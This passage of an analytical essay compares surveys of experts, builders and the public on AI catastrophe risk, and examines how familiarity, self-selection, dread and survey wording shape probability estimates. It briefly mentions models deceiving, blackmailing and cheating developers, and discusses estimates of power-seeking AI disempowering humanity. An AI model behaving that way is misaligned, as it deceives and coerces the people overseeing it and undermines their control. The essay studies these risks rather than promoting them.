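The most detailed comparison for AI is by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge*. They surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Each participant rated a random 15 of these for how likely they were, how risky for the participant personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100.

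Average perceived risk was 19.3 among the experts and 34.7 among the public. The experts also thought the scenarios more likely and more useful. Brauner and colleagues describe the differences as generally small. The table shows a good deal of variation between scenarios.

| Within ten years, AI ... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
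| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 | 16 | 49 |
| independently drives automobiles | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |
| can recreate itself | 12 | 21 | 60 | 52 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | 58 | 47 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |

The experts saw far less risk than the public in self-driving cars and in AI more intelligent than humans. They saw more risk in AI that divides society, copies itself or knows everything about them. Each expert rated only 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts can have rated any given one. The smaller differences may therefore be due to chance.

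The likelihood scores can't be read as probabilities. A score of −76 is close to the "will not happen" end of a six-point scale, and an expert might choose that end for a 1% chance or a 5% one. The risk scores don't measure severity alone either, because both groups gave a lower score to AI destroying humanity than to AI knowing everything about them. Participants probably lowered their risk ratings for things they thought unlikely. The ratings therefore can't replace the catastrophe estimates that other surveys ask AI researchers for.

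Still, both groups were rating future AI, and the group that knew present AI better was calmer about it. This is some evidence that familiarity with present systems is related to fear of future ones. In 2007, Siegrist and colleagues found a similar gap for nanotechnology in a survey of 375 lay people and 46 experts. The scientists' greater worry about certain health effects is compatible with this, since experts can see less risk overall but more risk in a few areas.

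Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity may have reduced the experts' perception of risk, but their survey can't separate familiarity from other differences between the experts and the public. The two groups differed in the kinds of ways Rowe and Wright had warned about. About 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public. The experts' median age was 36.5, and the public's was 51. The researchers recruited the experts largely through their own academic contacts and lists of recent authors, and surveyed them in English. A panel company recruited the public, who answered in German.

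The survey counted as an expert anyone with more than a year of experience in AI and at least basic knowledge of it. Half of the 119 people in this group called themselves experts or recognized authorities, and the median experience was five years. They probably knew a lot about AI research, but there is no reason to assume that many of them had worked on a frontier model.

The survey is also somewhat old for AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the public's answers in December 2024, so those respondents knew only systems from 2024 or earlier.

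### People who use today's AI

Other studies measure contact with AI more directly but ask mostly about present systems. In *Between AI fear and digital agency*, Barisione, Rama and Marolla (2025) surveyed 1,800 people about how generative AI could change the way people come to know things, for instance by making fake content hard to tell from real. People who were good with technology or used social media a lot saw less risk, and those unfamiliar with generative AI tended to be more afraid.

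The survey also included an experiment in which the researchers showed people political content related to generative AI. This made them more sensitive to the risks, especially if they knew little about AI. People with more contact with AI were calmer on average, but seeing this content raised concern, so the type of contact matters. Barisione and colleagues suggest that confident users may underestimate the threat to society while inexperienced ones may overestimate it, and they don't treat the calmer group as more accurate.

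*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 300 Italian workers, of whom 156 worked in information technology (IT) and 144 in other fields. Participants rated seven digital threats, including phishing, malware and generative AI. The questionnaire defined generative AI by naming present products such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

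Generative AI was the least familiar of the seven threats and scored high on both dread and unknown risk. Even so, participants rated it as less risky than having their passwords stolen, and it was one of the two least risky threats, along with browsing the internet. Across all seven, perceived risk rose with dread but was only weakly related to unknown risk, and sometimes not significantly.

The researchers then sorted participants into four groups by their patterns of answers. IT workers were more common in two of them. Both groups thought digital threats were fairly well understood, but one dreaded them quite strongly and the other dreaded them the least of the four. Working in IT was therefore associated with seeing the threats as better understood, but much less consistently with dreading them less. Because the groups were based on answers about all seven threats, they don't show what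 IT workers thought of AI in particular.

IT workers were also more optimistic about themselves. Participants compared their own risk with that of people of the same age and level of IT expertise. Both IT workers and the others thought they were safer, and IT workers thought so more strongly, even though the comparison already accounted for expertise. Carbone and colleagues suggest that technical competence can create an illusion of control. An engineer may well be better than most people at avoiding a phishing email, but that skill would not protect them in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

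A review of 64 studies, *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), identifies familiarity, trust and privacy as key factors in how people perceive AI's risks. Brauner and colleagues, in their 2024 article, cite what appears to be an earlier version of this review as finding that familiarity and trust reduce perceived risk. The review is about narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and most of the studies concern health, consumer behaviour and finance. These are mostly uses of AI that people can already encounter. A finding that patients accept a diagnostic tool more readily once they are used to it would be weak evidence about superintelligence.

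Knowledge about AI may affect perceived risk differently from familiarity. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. In the same year, Novozhilova and colleagues found that people with more technological competence and familiarity with AI trusted it more. Both findings could be true of the same person, who might trust a chatbot with an email but worry about AI's effect on elections.

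### Who ends up working with a technology

Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may refuse a job developing it, just as someone who worries about smoking may never start. This self-selection can make working with a technology seem to reduce fear of it even when it has no effect.

Suppose 50 people score the risk of AI at 30 and another 50 score it at 60. Forty of the calmer people but only ten of the worried ones take jobs in AI, and nobody changes their mind. The average score is then 36 among the AI workers and 54 among everyone else. Familiarity plays no part in that 18-point gap, which is slightly larger than the one Brauner and colleagues found.

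Self-selection could even hide an effect in the opposite direction. If working on AI raised every worker's score by 10 points, their average would be 46, still below other people's average of 54. A survey taken then would find AI workers less afraid than other people, even though the work had made each of them more afraid.

Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't show what causes what, because they questioned each person only once. The review of 64 studies found a lack of systematic research on how people's perceptions of AI's risks form. Surveys also include only people who choose to answer. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 AI researchers, and only 139 went past the first page.

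At frontier companies, self-selection may work in the opposite direction. If the worried people in the example above had taken the jobs instead, perhaps to make the technology safer, the AI workers would have averaged 54 and everyone else 36. Working with AI would then appear to make people more worried, again without having changed anyone's mind. A company that recruits people who already take catastrophe seriously could show this pattern, while a university department that recruits people who like solving technical problems might show the reverse.

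People also choose when to leave. Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, so a survey of its staff a month later would have missed him. If worried people leave more often than calm ones, the remaining staff will look calmer on average each year even if none of them has become less afraid.

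## The reply that builders are judging future systems

Self-selection could explain why a company has many worried people, but it doesn't settle whether years of working with AI models should have calmed them. According to the future-systems reply, there is no reason to expect that, because the models they know are not the ones they fear. The reply has five premises:

1. If familiarity with a technology lowers its perceived risk, it lowers the perceived risk of other technologies only as far as people think of them as alike.
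2. Builders are familiar with present systems.
3. Builders' catastrophe estimates mostly concern future systems.
4. Nobody is familiar with future systems.
5. Builders don't think future systems will be so much like present ones that feeling safe with present ones is a reason to feel safe with future ones.

Therefore, familiarity with present systems need not lower builders' catastrophe estimates.

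Nobody can use or work on something that doesn't exist, so premise 4 is true by definition. The other premises are empirical. Few people would dispute that builders know present systems well. Psychologists would have to study whether being calm about one technology makes people calmer about another. Researchers would have to ask builders what systems they have in mind when they give an estimate, and how closely they expect those systems to resemble today's models.

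In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reserves his civilizational concerns for "powerful AI", which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. He says millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. That supports premise 3. But he also expects powerful AI to be similar in form to today's large language models, and thinks it could be only a year or two away. This makes premise 5 less secure in his case, since he might reasonably expect some of what he knows about present models to apply to powerful AI.

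### How much familiarity with present systems can matter

Some invented numbers show how the reply works. Suppose an engineer thinks present systems have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that someone builds far more capable AI, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. Her overall estimate is then:

0.1% + (60% × 10%) = 6.1%

Adding the two parts overstates the total by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, because both catastrophes could happen. The table shows what happens when her views change.

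| What changes | Risk from present systems | Chance someone builds far more capable AI | Chance of catastrophe if they do | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 60% | 10% | 6.1% |
| Present systems seem half as risky | 0.05% | 60% | 10% | 6.05% |
| Future systems seem half as risky | 0.1% | 60% | 5% | 3.1% |
| Both seem less risky, but progress seems faster | 0.05% | 90% | 8% | 7.25% |

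If years of uneventful work halve the risk she sees in present systems, her total falls only to 6.05%. Even if she came to think they were perfectly safe, her total would still be 6%. So familiarity with present systems can make her much calmer about AI overall only if it also lowers the 10%.

The last row shows that familiarity could also raise the engineer's estimate by making her think someone is more likely to build the future systems. Her total is higher even though she now sees less danger in both present and future systems. Amodei writes that watching five years of progress from inside Anthropic has made him feel its pace. People who work with AI may thus become more worried about catastrophe without seeing any particular system as more dangerous.

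Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, made an estimate of this kind in a report on AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Carlsmith split the argument into six claims, gave each a probability, and reached a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points for scenarios the six claims leave out. Shah assigned his own probabilities without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%.

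Eli Lifland, a forecaster, objects in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that splitting the argument this way probably makes the total too low, because it encourages readers to ask whether one particular system would disempower humanity rather than whether every developer will avoid deploying such a system. He also cites Nate Soares's argument that people hesitate to give very high probabilities, which matters a lot when six claims are multiplied. Six claims at 90% give a total of 53%, but at 80% the total is only 26%. Carlsmith replies in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to go wrong. He added a version with fewer premises as a partial check.

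The invented 10% is even less specific, because it covers everything that could happen after someone builds far more capable AI. Amodei thinks experience has influenced his view of this risk. He is somewhat sceptical of the theoretical argument that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power, because more than a decade of dealing with messy AI systems has taught him how often neat stories turn out wrong. He thinks that people who don't build AI every day badly underestimate this. But developers have also seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat, and he takes this as evidence that AI is hard to control. His experience seems to have made him less sure that future AI will be disastrous, but also less willing to rule it out. At least one builder therefore treats present systems as evidence about future ones, though the strength of that evidence is a separate question.

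### The modest rescue and the strong rescue

Suppose the premises are roughly true. The reply could then help the psychometric paradigm in either of two ways.

The modest version of this reply is that builders aren't a counterexample to the idea that familiarity reduces fear. Someone who cycles to work every day may be relaxed about bicycles, but nobody would expect this to make them relaxed about motorcycles. Similarly, builders may be calm about present models and afraid of future ones. In that case, their estimates wouldn't support the idea either, because they wouldn't be a test of it.

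This reply also weakens a common reason for taking builders' fears seriously. Newspapers report builders' estimates of AI risk partly because builders know AI so well. If future AI is as unfamiliar to builders as to everyone else, their familiarity with present systems gives those estimates less authority. They may still have other advantages, such as understanding how training works or knowing the arguments about risk.

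If a strong version of this reply is right, the paradigm explains the builders' fear. Future AI is new to them and they dread it, so we would expect them to see it as very risky. The bias argument would then apply to builders as much as to the public. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* similarly attributes the public's fear of new technology, including nuclear fission and genetic engineering, to status quo bias (a tendency to overvalue what one already has) and a wish to avoid uncertainty.

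Part of the strong rescue is plausible. In his 1987 article, Slovic extended his earlier point about overconfidence, writing that experts' judgements appear prone to many of the same biases as the public's, particularly when experts must go beyond the available data and rely on intuition. In *Risk*, a guide to controversies about hazards, Fischhoff explains that experts use more judgement the further they extrapolate, and rely on it entirely when there are no credible data. His example is estimating how often sabotage will occur ten years from now at a plant that hasn't been built yet. An estimate of how often superintelligence would kill everyone is at least as speculative.

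Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from research on the quality of experts' probabilities. Experts' judgements are often invalid in fields with low "learnability", where they lack relevant background data or don't find out how their predictions turned out. Weather forecasters have both data and feedback, and Fischhoff reports that when they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A builder who gives a 10% chance of human extinction has no earlier human extinctions to count, and couldn't use the outcome to improve later forecasts if extinction happened.

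But unreliable estimates aren't necessarily too high. Fischhoff's evidence on experts mostly concerns overconfidence. For example, physicists have repeatedly published ranges for constants such as the speed of light that did not include later, better values. A critic who knew only that these ranges were too narrow couldn't tell whether to raise or lower the physicists' next estimate. Similarly, to discount a builder's 10%, a critic needs a reason to think it is too high.

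In the strong rescue, that reason is dread. (Newness would be a poor one, since the rating studies linked it only weakly to perceived risk.) But Brauner and colleagues describe a consistent pattern across several technologies in which perceived risk is lower where perceived benefit is higher. Amodei expects enormous benefits from powerful AI, including in medicine and economic development, and he defines it the same way when he writes about its benefits and its dangers. The benefits he expects should therefore make future AI seem less risky to him, even if dread should make it seem very risky. A defender of the strong rescue who cites only dread is leaving out evidence from the same paradigm that weakens the argument.

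### If the object can change after the result

If defenders of the theory that familiarity reduces fear can wait to see builders' answers before deciding what builders were judging, then no answer counts against the theory. Many builders are worried, and a defender can say that they were thinking of future AI, which is new to everyone. If builders had been calm, the defender could have said that they were used to AI.

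Fischhoff describes a general version of this problem. He writes that with enough possible explanations, one can always construct a theory that fits a set of past events as closely as one likes. Such theories tend to do much worse on new cases. He mentions a criticism that foreign affairs analysts had theories so complicated that any imaginable data would have fit them.

The best answer is for researchers to define the future system, decide how to measure familiarity with present ones, and write down which results would count against their hypothesis, all before asking anyone for an estimate. Amodei shows that a builder can define the system in advance, because he took his definition of powerful AI from an earlier essay about its benefits rather than inventing it to explain why he was afraid.

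A questionnaire can also specify what respondents are judging, although its wording may influence their answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, refused to take part in a survey about AI's future because many of the questions were asked from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. When Ananya Karanam and her colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries, few mentioned an existential threat. An open question lets respondents choose what to discuss, so their answers show what worries them but not how likely they think a catastrophe from superintelligence is.

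The definition also has to stay fixed as AI improves. If "future AI" always means whatever comes after the latest model, nobody can become familiar with it, and the claim that familiarity would reduce fear of it can't be tested. Amodei's definition is better in this respect because it includes abilities that developers could test for, such as proving unsolved mathematical theorems. At some point, people could agree that powerful AI exists and see how their fears change.

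Future research can test the psychometric paradigm fairly if researchers specify in advance which AI systems builders are judging. The estimates builders have already given don't count as a successful prediction of the paradigm, because nobody specified the systems before hearing those estimates.

### Bias without a measured harm

Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, adopt a definition of cognitive bias as thinking that reliably distorts "some aspect of objective reality". To show that people overrate a hazard, one would normally compare their judgement with the harm the hazard does. This was possible for most of the hazards in the 1979 comparison of experts and lay people, but it isn't possible for AI that nobody has built, because there are no deaths to count.

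This is a particular problem for the view that policy should follow the statistics when the public disagrees with them. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, concludes that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law will follow statistical evidence instead. That advice is useful for pesticides, but it doesn't tell a regulator what to do about superintelligence, because the statistics don't exist and the available experts disagree.

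Fischhoff goes further and argues that nobody knows the actual risks of any hazard. Even an expert's figure contains some judgement, so a supposed conflict between real and perceived risk is a conflict between two sets of perceptions. His example is nuclear power. When he wrote, reactors had run for a combined 500 to 1,000 years, by one count, without a full-scale meltdown. But even if the true chance of a meltdown had been one in 1,000 per reactor each year, there would still have been a better than one-in-three chance of getting through 1,000 reactor-years without one. He points out that engineers had also been learning from experience and making reactors safer, which made that experience less useful for predicting the future.

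One good answer from a defender of the bias argument is that researchers can look for inconsistency without knowing the true risk. Wright and colleagues distinguish the validity of probabilities from their coherence, meaning whether they fit together logically. If a builder gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years and an 8% chance within thirty, at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

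Researchers can also test how people respond to evidence. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, stress the importance of comparing people with an optimal model, such as Bayesian belief revision, which specifies how far a given piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose a builder starts with a 10% chance that future AI will be disastrous, then sees a test result that she considers twice as likely if future AI will be safe as if it will be disastrous. Her estimate should fall to about 5%. If dread keeps it at 10%, she has made an error that researchers can detect before superintelligence exists.

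A critic could also test whether the same builders overrate other new and dreaded hazards whose harm is known. If they did, the critic would have better reason to suspect that they overrate future AI too, but still wouldn't know by how much. Other biases may also push the estimate down. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, list several reasons why people don't engage with warnings of extinction, including exponential growth bias (a tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps multiplying) and a reluctance to think about death. Davies and Roy-Stang point out that a single bias can work both ways. People judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily, so repeated headlines about doom might make them overestimate the risk of extinction. But nobody can remember a human extinction, which might make them underestimate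 it.

Ben Garfinkel argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that even unbiased people can also give higher estimates for poorly understood risks. For example, two possible catastrophes might each have a 10% chance of being a serious threat. If scientists can easily study the first, there is a 90% chance they will find that it isn't serious. The estimate for the second stays at 10% if they can't make much progress on it. Someone who follows the evidence perfectly will probably end up more afraid of the less understood threat. Garfinkel thinks this may partly explain why people who study existential risk worry more about AI than about climate change, and he doesn't think it makes them irrational.

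His argument depends on the starting figure. One commenter objected that about 99% of ideas that first sound like threats to humanity later look implausible, which would justify starting at no more than about 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant only the few most plausible ideas, and that for something like the collapse of honeybee populations he would start below 1%. Neither of them can look up the correct figure for AI, and Garfinkel acknowledges that this is one reason people's estimates differ so much.

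### Whether dread is a mistake

The bias argument is that dread distorts people's judgement, but several of the ratings that make up dread risk describe real features of a hazard. If future AI could kill everyone and nobody could stop it, people would have good reason to be concerned.

Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year, and another kills 100,000 people about once every thousand years. Both kill 100 people a year on average. Someone who knows this may still worry more about the second because they care more about avoiding a disaster on that scale. Fischhoff considers this a question of values, which expertise about deaths doesn't settle. He adds that it "does not go without saying" that society should apply a stricter standard to hazards with catastrophic potential.

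The best answer to this objection is that caring more about a catastrophe doesn't make it more likely. If a builder's dread of extinction raised her estimate of its probability from 5% to 10%, that would be a mistake even if the dread was reasonable. So the objection is a much better defense of high ratings of perceived risk, which can include how much a person cares, than of high estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

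The two aren't always easy to tell apart, however. Dread risk includes how controllable people find a hazard, and controllability also affects how likely a catastrophe is. Amodei argues that intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability together could be a recipe for existential danger. Builders who think AI will be hard to control would therefore score it high on dread and give high estimates of the chance of catastrophe. A survey could find that dread scores and catastrophe estimates were closely related even if dread had no effect on the estimates.

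### Why a high estimate doesn't reveal its cause

A builder's estimate of 10% doesn't by itself show what produced it. The builder may be responding to evidence or to dread, but the same answer could also arise because worried people are more likely to take the job, because builders have incentives to make the product sound powerful, because such numbers are normal in their intellectual community, or because they are competing with developers they consider reckless.

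Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the founders started the company because they thought AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, and "we aren't confident it will go well". Their fear can't have come from building Anthropic's models, since it was part of why they started the company, but it might have come from their earlier work on AI. *Core views* also acknowledges that almost everyone who has thought they were working on one of the biggest developments in history has been wrong.

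Incentives don't always encourage high estimates either. Fischhoff notes that when knowledge is very specialized, all the relevant experts may work for a technology's promoters, leaving nobody competent to discover troublesome facts. We would then expect builders to say that AI is safe. If marketing were the explanation, we would expect them to say it is dangerous, so a critic who appeals to incentives should say beforehand which kind matters more.

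### What each reading predicts

The modest and strong rescues make different predictions.

| | Modest rescue | Strong rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Compared with the public, builders see less risk in present AI, but the difference shrinks or disappears for future AI | Builders and the public both give higher estimates the newer and more dreaded they find future AI |
| Experiments | Using a present model lowers its perceived risk but has little effect on estimates for future AI | Making future AI seem newer or more dreadful raises estimates, even when the evidence of danger is the same |
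| Change over time | Fear of a system falls after people have worked with it, but fear of later systems need not | Fear of a system falls with use, even if people learn nothing new about its safety |

The surveys so far don't clearly favour either rescue. The academic AI experts thought AI less likely to destroy humanity than the German public did, which counts somewhat against the modest rescue, though familiarity may not be the reason. Three experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain count somewhat against the strong rescue. The University of Zurich reports that participants worried more about present problems such as discrimination and disinformation than about a future catastrophe. If being new and dreaded were enough to make a hazard alarming, one might expect the reverse. But people can worry less about a catastrophe because they think it unlikely or far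 off, and most of the participants were not builders.

A better survey would ask the same people to rate a present system and a clearly defined future one for newness, dread and benefit, and to estimate the chance that each causes a catastrophe. Researchers could then see whether people who are calm about present AI are also calm about future AI, and whether the pattern differs between builders and others.

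Change over time is harder to interpret, because Garfinkel's argument also implies that fear will probably fall. If there is a 10% chance that AI is a serious threat, there is about a 90% chance that better evidence will make people less worried, whether or not they were biased. If builders lowered their estimates after several years of working with a powerful system, that would not prove their earlier fears were excessive. They might have learned that the system was safe, or just got used to it. To tell the difference, researchers would need to compare people who had used the system a lot but knew little about its safety tests with people who had studied the tests but hardly used the system.

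## What surveys ask AI researchers and builders to estimate

The future-systems reply assumes that catastrophe estimates are about AI that nobody has built yet. This is easy to check for surveys because researchers publish their questions. The assumption holds for most of the well-known figures, but often because the researchers told respondents to think about the future.

### The questions AI Impacts asks

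The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes its 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. All had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals. They were about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted, according to its *FAQ*.

In one version of the main question, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority gave large numbers.

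The word "future" excludes present systems, but this version has no deadline. One respondent could have been thinking of next year's models and another of a machine built in 2150. AI Impacts randomly gave other respondents one of two similar versions, one of which was limited to the next hundred years. The median answer to each of the three versions was either 5% or 10%.

AI Impacts also asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median probability for the worst outcome was again 5%. In 2023 they collectively gave such machines a 50% chance of existing by 2047, so they were not judging the chatbots they used at work.

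Other surveys use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 AI experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. In this study, a catastrophic outcome could be a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. People could cause a loss of that size with existing AI models or slightly better ones, so familiarity with present systems might well affect these answers.

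News coverage can obscure this difference. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the study as finding a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, just after citing Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade. The percentages match, but the study counts a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, which is far less severe than human extinction.

Researchers also disagree about which kinds of AI already exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 22% thought that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, already exists. About 26% thought the same of self-improving AI. This is a small press poll, but it suggests that "future AI" may no longer mean the same thing to everyone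 who answers a survey.

### Whether estimates fell as AI became familiar

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, and almost all the questions were identical across the first three waves (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The 2022 wave came before ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, researchers had been able to use chatbots for two years. If familiarity with present AI reduced fear of future AI, and nothing else changed, the estimates should have fallen.

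| Wave | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The last column is about future AI advances in general, except for 2016, where it is about high-level machine intelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a median of 5% for an extremely bad long-run effect.

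AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and heard from 2,052 people, a response rate of about 10%. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. Across all three versions of the extinction question, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

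The median for the general question doubled in a little over a year, but this exaggerates how much the answers changed. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. For example, if 49% of respondents say 10% and the rest say 5%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if another two in every hundred switch to 10%.

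The waves also sampled different people. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded its sample from two publication venues to six, so that wave is hard to compare with 2022. It used the same six in 2024, but the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. AI Impacts did not track individuals, so we can't tell from its figures whether anyone who had used the models for two years became calmer.

Respondents in 2024 also expected high-level machine intelligence five years sooner than those in 2023. That alone could raise their estimates of risk, because it leaves less time to solve the safety problems. Familiarity might have calmed researchers somewhat while faster progress worried them more. The survey waves are evidence against a calming effect strong enough to outweigh everything else, at least up to December 2024. They don't show how researchers reacted to the much more capable models released since.

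The dates also deserve caution because they can shift with the wording of the question. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the even-chance date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definitions differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. Wording might also affect probability estimates.

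### Dietterich's objection and AI Impacts' defence

Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in an AI Impacts survey because of how it framed its questions. If sceptics stay away, the remaining respondents will be more worried than researchers in general. Scientific American also reports the criticism that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

AI Impacts has a good response to the concern about selection bias in its survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Only about 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that few respondents were safety researchers. Among those who had thought about these impacts a little or very little, the median estimate was still 5%.

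Grace concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. She also knows of a few people who declined because of their views. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might be about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts there are so many. At 10%, they would make up 8.5% of the people invited. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents were like the respondents, a finding that half of researchers gave 5% or more would drop to about 46%. That is a real difference, but the opinion would still be common.

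Selection can also lower the estimates. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher estimates. People who are optimistic about AI may also be more likely to become AI researchers. By contrast, the audience at the Harvard event was strongly selected for worry. Before the event, their median answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question was in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the researchers' median.

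AI Impacts is less convincing on framing. It compared four questions and got similar answers, but all four mention human extinction, so the comparison can't show what people would have answered without that prompt. Asking people to divide 100% among five outcomes might also encourage them to put a few per cent on the worst one just because it is listed. That can't fully explain the answers, because the questions without the five outcomes produced similar medians.

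AI Impacts discusses the worry that people who aren't used to probabilities may say 5% when they mean something far smaller. This is plausible for someone who answers 5%, but much less so for the quarter of respondents in 2024 who answered 25% or more.

Grace calls the figures rough estimates and doesn't claim that they are reliable forecasts. She thinks they are useful partly because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The survey is good evidence against that assumption, but much weaker evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

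### Asking what worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues criticize AI Impacts on different grounds in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They object to treating researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and argue that asking them for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Their University College London survey instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

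In June and July 2024, the survey team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. About 7.6% started the survey, and the analysis used 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited. AI Impacts points out that this response rate is well below the 15% in its own survey, that the team doesn't appear to report checking whether non-respondents differed, and that the analysis left out about a fifth of completed surveys. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations, which means few can have been builders.

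Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at about 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and lost jobs at 7%. Another 4% mentioned the alignment or control of AI, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately. Some of that 4% may also have been thinking of existential risk, but the two groups together make up at most about 7%.

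O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than as a potential superintelligence. The answers give some support to this. One respondent wrote that he was worried about what people do with fairly stupid AI, not about a superintelligent machine going rogue. But only about one researcher in nine mentioned even the most common answer, malicious use, and leaving it out doesn't mean the others think it is unlikely.

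A researcher could truthfully name misinformation as her greatest worry in one survey and give a 10% probability that future AI causes human extinction in the other. She might worry more about misinformation because she sees it every week and thinks fake videos are already damaging elections, whereas she thinks any extinction would come after 2040. A colleague might give extinction only a 1% chance but worry about it most, because it would be irreversible.

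AI Impacts found something like the first pattern in its 2024 survey. Researchers rated how much concern various scenarios over the next thirty years deserved. 83% thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The same researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10%.

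Many AI researchers also seem to see both large benefits and large risks in AI. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but AI Impacts reports that nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. The finding that people see less risk where they see more benefit is therefore hard to apply directly to AI researchers.

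The open question doesn't specify present or future AI, and most respondents chose harms that current systems, or people using them, can already cause. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers considered future AI because the question required it. So the reply is right that their estimates refer to future AI, but a 10% answer doesn't show that a researcher spends much time thinking about superintelligence, let alone dreading it.

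### Knowing the arguments for concern

Severin Field asked more directly about what researchers know. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, he emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a 10% response rate. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. He defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research, so his respondents were also judging a future system.

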